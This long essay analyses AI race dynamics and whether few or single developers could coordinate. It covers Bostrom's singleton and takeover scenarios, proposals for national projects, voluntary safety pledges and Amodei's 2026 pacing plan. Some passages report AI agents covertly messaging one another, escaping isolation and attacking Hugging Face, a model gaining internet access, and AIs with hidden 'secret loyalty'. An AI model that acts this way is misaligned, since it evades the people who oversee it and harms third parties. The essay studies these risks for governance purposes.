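The cartel formula and Fudenberg and Koh's model have no finish line, but an AI race may have one. Suppose rivals take a year to respond to cheating, firms discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, and there is some chance each year that the race ends and eliminates all later profits. If that chance is zero, an agreement can hold with up to 11 developers. At 20 per cent, the limit falls to three, and at 50 per cent, an agreement cannot hold even between two. The formula also leaves out the possibility that cheating helps a developer to win, which would make an agreement even harder to sustain. However, developers that fear a disaster have a reason for restraint that cartel members lack, since price cutting endangers nobody's life.

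Cheating may also be harder to detect among AI developers than in a cartel. A firm that undercuts a cartel has to offer its lower price to customers, and its rivals eventually lose sales. Even so, industrial suppliers often keep their prices private, and 79 per cent of the cartels Levenstein and Suslow studied exchanged sales information so that members could check on one another. A developer that races ahead with an unreleased model may not take any sales from its rivals, and as the table of response times shows, the delay before rivals notice can harm an agreement more than several extra members would.

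Retaliation is also more dangerous in an AI race than in a cartel. A price war costs a cartel money, but a developer that answers cheating by racing adds to the risk of a disaster that would harm it too. Compensation may be a better model. Its closest equivalent in AI is Stafford and Trager's proposal that the leader share older technology with a rival that holds back.

The experiments on communication give some hope that four or six developers could coordinate, if competition law lets them talk. But the players in those experiments could all see what was happening to their profits, and no newcomer could enter the market.

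The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would work for AI only if members could withhold something that outsiders want. Customs officers can stop CFCs and refrigerators at the border, but a trained AI model is a file, and once a developer has published its weights, no member of an agreement can keep it from anyone.

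## Would a single developer settle the matter?

Developers that agree to hold back have to trust each other, catch cheats and stop outsiders from overtaking them. A lone developer wouldn't need such an agreement, so some people have proposed cutting the number to one. Whether this would make AI safer depends partly on who has power over the developer that remains.

### One developer and one authority

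A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest authority, has at least two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if its followers treated each other better than they treated everyone else and could detect and punish violations. Once enough people had adopted the code, the rest would gain by joining them, much as countries gained by joining the Montreal Protocol.

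Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve:

- arms races with very destructive weapons
- a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone could have shared
- extreme inequality, for example if one group used superintelligence to take what it wanted from the rest of humanity
- evolutionary pressures that lead to a terrible future

According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. So, almost by definition, a singleton could stop an AI race, whether it had one developer under it or 20.

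A single developer would not necessarily be a singleton. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A company alone at the frontier would still be subject to a government that could tax it, regulate it or shut it down. Bostrom's third problem is a reason to want some higher authority before any developer gets too far ahead.

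Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, but warns that if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. When a single country ruins its economy, other countries can overtake it, its people can leave and foreign ideas can reach it. Nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it, and it might use surveillance to stay in power forever.

### How a lead could turn into control

*Superintelligence* describes how the leading AI project might become a singleton. It would first need a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to take over the world. How large a lead it needs depends on the speed of the takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably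 go through it at the same time.

In Bostrom's intermediate example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. It then takes three more months to reach superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the leader has a superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and Bostrom thinks that would be decisive.

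More generally, the lead must be longer than the final, fast stretch. A six-week lead, like the one that separated the top developers from Google in October, would be too short if that stretch took three months but long enough if it took one. For comparison, Bostrom found that across six strategic technologies of the Cold War, the second superpower was between one month (human spaceflight) and 60 months (missiles with several warheads) behind the first.

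A lead might not last or be decisive. Followers can copy, which is usually easier than inventing, though Bostrom replies that a follower far enough behind may not understand the leader's methods well enough to use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects further doubts from other scholars. Spies could steal the leader's advances, and new ideas still have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a country worried about losing its nuclear deterrent could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

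The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised another objection in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He argued that even if a project with a budget of a billion dollars became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. On this view, only a rapid and surprising change would give one project a decisive advantage. The first point is weaker for a richer developer, because one with a budget of $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive to produce as much.

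A project with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. Bostrom points out that people who seize power together have to fear each other afterwards. If 60 members of a group of 100 push out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 may later push out the other 25, so each of them has some reason to follow the rules. An AI that acted as a single agent would not face this risk.

Governments could try to stop any one developer from getting far ahead. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest making the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of any model that took a tenth as much effective computing power to train as its best one. They also suggest cheap public access to models near the frontier, and outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its AI. The first two measures would prevent a takeover by keeping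 other developers close behind the leader, rather than by reducing the number of developers to one.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The best-known plan for voluntarily reducing the number of developers comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

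It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company that did not include it, and *OpenAI just changed its principals* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. *Update* (Not For Private Gain, 2026), from a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that when California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they required the new company to adopt the charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. The campaign has asked OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain how it has prepared to keep it.

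Even if OpenAI confirms the promise, OpenAI will still be the one to judge whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success. Closeness to success has become harder to judge. Tech Trenches, a technology newsletter, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" in September and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A company that believes its own model has opened the AGI era is unlikely to decide that a rival is about to get there first. Each of the leading developers can also reasonably expect to win when they are only weeks apart.

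The promise is also easiest to believe from a company that would rather help a careful rival than beat it. Such a company has what Armstrong and colleagues call low enmity, so it has little reason to cut corners even without the promise. The merger would also have to include every company that is close. If OpenAI had stepped aside for Anthropic in October, Google would still have been close behind.

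Altman now seems to want something different. The April principles describe periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which sounds more like developers following a common rule than merging. Altman also argues against leaving superintelligence under the control of a few companies, and wrote in a blog post quoted by Euronews that the aim should be "for no one to have the ring".

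### One national project

Other proposals would have a government merge the developers. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world depends on staying ahead of China.

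A single project would end the race between American companies. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that this would achieve as much as it seems to, because a government could also restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can improve safety too, when companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. An online commenter was unconvinced, having seen no such race to the top over the previous year. The commenter added that regulation strict enough to work, with one process deciding who may train which models and when, would amount to centralisation. An author replied that by "centralisation" they meant only that a single project trains the underlying models.

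They disagree partly about the difference between a developer and an authority. The critic wanted one authority and thought a single project was a good way to get it. But a government that can merge its leading companies can probably also impose a common rule on them without giving one organisation all of the technology.

The effect on China is harder to predict. A country with a longer lead has more time to pause when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that separate American companies would reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and China would reach it in 42. The United States could pause for six months and still be first. If American companies pooled their chips and got there in 30 months, the United States could pause for 12. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and got there in 34 months, the United States could pause for only four.

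Davidson and Hadshar think China would probably respond, and might also try harder to slow the American project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could use up some of the time gained from pooling chips. A government that had set up the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment, however long its lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American project could start such a race.

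Merging could also backfire if it made the remaining rivals more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race where teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', six companies with an enmity of 0.3 run a 44 per cent risk of disaster at μ = 1. If they merge into two national projects with an enmity of 1, meaning that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the risk rises to 50 per cent.

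Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the dangers of a US national project against three alternatives. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and the ratings are their own judgements:

| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
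| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| International ability to halt AI, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Barnett and Scher think that moving from several companies to one project makes misuse less likely, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models. But it also makes war and tyranny more likely, and it does not bring the risk of losing control below "high". Only the international halt, which is a shared rule, gets a low rating for loss of control. The comparison is less useful to people who think a halt is unachievable, and Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation as the halt's first drawback.

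### Theft, accidents and good examples

A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to break into, and it would have more money and government help for security. The critic of Davidson and Hadshar illustrated the advantage with made-up odds. In the example, a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide its efforts, so its chance against each one falls to 33 per cent, but its chance of stealing from at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent.

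This calculation assumes that each theft would be equally harmful and that the chances of theft are independent. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that a single project would be a more tempting target, and might attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it were much larger than the separate projects put together, it could have more staff and buildings to protect. They suspect that one project would do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The US government could also supply strong security to several companies, though they think they might be wrong about whether it would do this well enough.

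In the same exchange, the critic makes a more general argument for having few projects, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are AIs that nobody can control. If one such AI is enough for a catastrophe, humanity should draw as few times as possible and inspect each ball carefully. This reasoning underlies Gan's version of the race in which every lab is a separate source of danger.

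Davidson replied that one good project might also save everyone else. It could find and share a way to make AI safe, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AIs that seek power, which would push all developers and regulators to take more care. The two arguments lead to very different odds. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 40 per cent chance of making its AI safe. If one success is enough to protect the world, the chance of a good outcome is about 92 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single project. The chance with five projects drops to about 1 per cent if one failure is enough to destroy the world, because all five would have to succeed.

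Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on whether safe AIs could stop a dangerous one. The critic thinks attack is easier than defence, and that companies are unlikely to give away valuable secrets. Davidson expected the good example to matter more for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. Later in the discussion, after becoming more worried about races, one author guessed that two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

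### Who controls the only developer?

Davidson and Hadshar's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. People outside the project would have less access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. The project would probably also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies would, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency in an AI to favour its developer or some small group. This would all make it easier for a few people to seize control of the country.

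Good design could reduce the danger. The project's rules might allow it only to train models and test their safety, leaving private companies to adapt the models and sell access. But the project would have no competitors forcing it to serve customers, so it would open up its models only for as long as its rules required it to. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no convincing answer.

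Their best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. The conclusion depends on how likely one thinks AI itself is to take over. They put the risk from AIs with the wrong goals at less than 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept more concentrated power if a single project reduced that risk even modestly.

### A project shared between countries

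A project run by several countries would address some of these worries, since no single government would own the result. *Superintelligence* suggests that if enough countries pooled their resources, their project would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if any rivals had to stay small to avoid detection. *An international project to develop AGI*, a later work-in-progress note from Forethought, includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively describes such a project as feasible and desirable.

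Bostrom notes that countries have shared large scientific projects, such as the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider, mainly to split the cost. When security is at stake, a country that thinks it can succeed alone may prefer to work alone, and each member of a joint project may fear that another will use what it learns in a secret project at home. During the Second World War, the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also its ally.

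Attempts to include the main rival failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology, and no great power could veto punishments for violations. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could easily outvote it. Forty years later, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. The Americans would not even share their milking technology, so Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe the offer.

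A shared AI project would face the same choice of members. If only allies joined, it would still be racing against China. If the United States and China both joined, they would first have to trust each other enough to give up their separate efforts. That would take at least as much trust as keeping those efforts and agreeing to a common limit on them. A joint project might make cheating easier to spot, because each side's scientists would work beside the other's, but the rivals would need an agreement to start the project, so it cannot replace one.

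### Would a lone developer be careful?

Many of the race models assume that a lone developer is safe, and no company has been alone at the frontier long enough to test that assumption. Evidence from companies with rivals is weaker, but it helps to separate the mistakes that competition might explain from those that could happen at any developer.

Not For Private Gain describes such a case at OpenAI. From May 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills but said there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were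 responsible.

Pressure from rivals may have contributed to the quick restart. It less obviously explains why OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning were not running during the tests, or why staff had seen the message board without understanding what it meant. A company with no competitors could make the same mistakes, and it would have nobody outside with similar models to notice them.

OpenAI also has a safety committee that can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. That is evidence of restraint in a company with strong rivals. But the committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff.

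Funders can also press for speed. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026) that OpenAI's current board is putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors. A monopoly might relieve some of this pressure by making profits safer, but investors would still want those profits sooner. Davidson and Hadshar point out that teams inside the company would keep competing for computing power and credit.

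A state-run project would have no shareholders, but the government running it would have its own reasons to hurry. Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes this is unlikely to be patient with a project that asks for another six months of testing, even if it is the only American developer.

A lone developer might not stay alone. Davidson and Hadshar argue that rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second developer can take half the market and still make money. With revenue of $300 billion and a training cost of $100 billion, for example, two developers would each earn $150 billion and keep $50 billion after paying for training. A monopolist that slowed down for safety would give newcomers more time to catch up, so the threat of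 entry could make it hurry even before a rival appeared. To remove that threat, someone, perhaps the few governments that control the supply of advanced chips, would have to keep newcomers out.

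## Have the few leading developers coordinated?

The leading AI companies are a good test of whether a small number of developers can coordinate. Three companies were at or near the front in autumn 2026, and in September senior figures at all three publicly backed slower progress. By early December the companies had agreed on several ways of checking their models, but not on any limit to how fast they develop them. This suggests that having few developers is not enough to produce a shared limit.

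### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't describe, so the scores measure openness as well as conduct.

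Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, which helps all of them and requires each to give up little.

The pledge closest to a limit was made in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They were to publish their thresholds by a summit in Paris the following February. Several missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft. Many companies did eventually publish something, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 safety frameworks in 2025. But each company chose its own thresholds, so the pledge produced separate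 rules.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of these frameworks let a company relax its precautions if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, still in use in August 2026, allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must judge that doing so adds little to the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

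In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Perrigo (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, reported that the company would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

One reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous model is already available, a careful company that holds back an equally capable one protects few people and loses influence over the industry. The clauses also loosely resemble the strategy of copying an opponent's last move, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. But unlike that strategy, lowering safeguards does little to punish a careless rival and may endanger everyone else.

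The clauses also make the number of developers matter more. Suppose each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. A company with two rivals then has a 19 per cent chance of being allowed to relax its own precautions, and a company with nine rivals has a 61 per cent chance. OpenAI's clause limits the damage by requiring it to stay more careful than the offender, but how far standards can fall still depends on the least careful developer.

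Someone also has to judge when a model has reached a threshold. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for this. The report came shortly after OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking ability, the framework's most dangerous rating.

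### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggested to him that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

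Amodei did not propose a halt. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei hoped this would buy an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability. The plan has three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who had committed to it by mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models | Anthropic, followed by OpenAI |
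| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it | Nobody |

The limit on speed is part of the second step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, so Anthropic committed only to the step it could take alone.

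*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier". Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman later said AI progress would still be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be".

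Other companies disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each lab already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought market forces were enough. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it. Support was therefore strongest among the leading developers, who have the most to lose if they slow down and the others do not.

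David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and suggested that if they didn't, their real aim was to have rules written in their favour. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the agreement rare but noted that other forces still pushed for speed. Money was one such force. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

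Anthropic kept its own commitment. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. They can publish independently but may have to accept delays and redactions.

Outsiders still can't tell whether any developer has slowed down. About two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's index. That doesn't prove bad faith, because the model might have come out sooner, or been more capable, without the extra care. A promise to slow down is very hard to check because nobody can observe how fast the company would have gone without it.

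### A pause by one company

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When it resumed, it cut off live internet access from frontier training and had its strongest models test the containment continually.

The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most important work even while rivals continue. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because OpenAI was repairing a fault in its own systems and no rival had promised to stop too. Eleven days is also short, even compared with the six weeks that separated Google from the leaders in October. OpenAI also continued its other business. On 29 September, during the pause, it launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant.

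### The White House accord

On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the first joint commitment to follow Amodei's essay. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

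- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no penalties, adds no regulatory requirements and does not limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. This fitted the administration's earlier approach. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes.

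*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies already had several of the practices in place. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is much closer to Zuckerberg and Huang's arguments from two weeks earlier than to Amodei's second step. The accord sets no limit on speed, perhaps because all six would not otherwise have signed, though Trump's dislike of new AI rules would explain the omission equally well.

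Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that, for now, the companies can decide how broad and strict their own oversight will be.

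### What one careful company can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies Gan's race model to both kinds of step, restraint by one lab and audits at all of them. Three labs start by spending half their computing power on capability research, and together run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. One of them then cuts its research to a fixed share and keeps to it:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are |
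|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row uses the share that a common rule would set. If one lab adopts that share alone, the reduction in risk is only 27 per cent of what it would be if the rule bound all three.

Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own work becoming safer. Each lab produces a third of the hazard in this model, so if the other two carried on as before, the risk would fall to about 61 per cent. The rivals' response removes only another 4 percentage points. They slow down a little because, with one competitor nearly out of the race, each already has almost an even chance of winning the prize and gains proportionally less from a further improvement. But if the prize were smaller compared with everything else the labs have at stake, a slight slowdown by one lab would make its rivals speed up instead.

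By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 per cent. This is a good reason to doubt that any company would restrain itself voluntarily. A pledge by all three labs would not hold in the model either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

These results are more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's because Gan's lab must choose one research share for the whole takeoff, while the firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can go back to racing if its rival doesn't slow down too. Companies can change their plans, so Gan probably exaggerates how much a lab would lose by trying to slow down. But if disaster depends on a single shared threshold, as in Polborn's model, Gan also exaggerates the benefit, because one lab's restraint would achieve nothing while a rival kept racing.

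Audits, by contrast, can make every lab more careful without changing what it gains from speed. Gan models them as an increase in the share of computing power that all three labs devote to safety. If that share is 25 per cent instead of 5, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from customers. The risk still falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on research. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would cancel between a quarter and a third of the improvement by racing faster.

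So the accord could be worth having even if it never slows anyone down. The 21-point reduction is slightly larger than the one from a single lab almost giving up research. But it assumes a fivefold increase in safety spending, and the accord doesn't require any increase. Gan also leaves out how well auditors and board committees do their jobs, so we can't tell from the model how much of that reduction the accord will produce.

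### The case for voluntary steps

Supporters of these steps can reply that a limit is useless until somebody can check that companies are following it. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. On this view, it was sensible for the companies to start with verification, and it is too soon to complain that they haven't agreed to limits.

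Voluntary steps are also quick. The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to go from banning above-ground nuclear tests to limiting missiles. Voluntary practices can also become law. AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish one.

Musk argues that government officials may struggle to judge whether a frontier model is safe, but that competitors could find problems in a week or two and would have an incentive "to keep the others honest". Competitors would also have an incentive to exaggerate the problems, which is one reason to give the job of checking models to a separate organisation. Hassabis has proposed a standards body, probably paid for by the industry, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

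Zuckerberg's defence of voluntary action implies that companies don't need to coordinate at all. Meta and its rivals face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, so each has its own reason to be careful. This incentive may work for ordinary accidents, but it works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost.

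Karpf mainly objects that companies whose profits depend on speed can't be relied on to restrain themselves. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. METR can report that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run. Publicity may still do some good, particularly now that Anthropic has shareholders and several governments are considering new laws.

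Others doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Motives matter more for voluntary steps, which a company can abandon when they become expensive, than for public and binding rules, which a company would have to follow even if it supported them for selfish reasons.

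### From checks to limits

On 30 November both leading companies moved closer to proposing an actual limit. Amodei set out principles for legislation in a second essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: requirements to assess risks, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally.

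On the same day, Altman and Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise over time, and that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. If every lab adopted this proposal, it would be a common rule in the full sense, because it would restrict what all of them may build.

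A rule like this needs a measure that all the labs accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. Labs can calculate perplexity with little compute, and it has usually fallen as models have grown more capable.

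Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This can make a model much better at its work without making it much better at predicting text.

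A limit on one measure of capability could redirect the race without slowing it, as the 1972 limit on missile launchers did when both superpowers added warheads instead. Even so, Kaplan's reply is more encouraging than a refusal, because the two companies are now arguing about what to limit. One has given its rival figures that could help settle that question, but neither has agreed to stop at any particular level.

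### Two countries

Almost all the companies that matter for a pause are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments could cover nearly all of them. In 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Their officials held a first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

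The nuclear statement is the most specific of these, but it was easy to make because neither government had shown much desire to let AI launch its missiles. Limiting frontier AI would be much harder, because both governments want it for economic and military reasons.

Since then, the United States and China have often taken different positions. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint declaration, but the United States refused to. That July, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, while the United States published a plan for winning the AI race. When officials from the two countries held talks in July 2026, one subject was the American complaint that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models, as Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

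Amodei's essay did not bring them closer. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the calls in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) but asked for practical solutions.

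The rivalry limits how much American companies can slow down, even if they all agree. Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over China and other authoritarian states. If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them. Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much safety different delays could buy, if a common rule covered all three labs:

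| Delay compared with racing | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 months | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 51 months | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. In this example, a delay of that length would reduce risk by less than 9 points, and the largest reductions would require a lead of several years.

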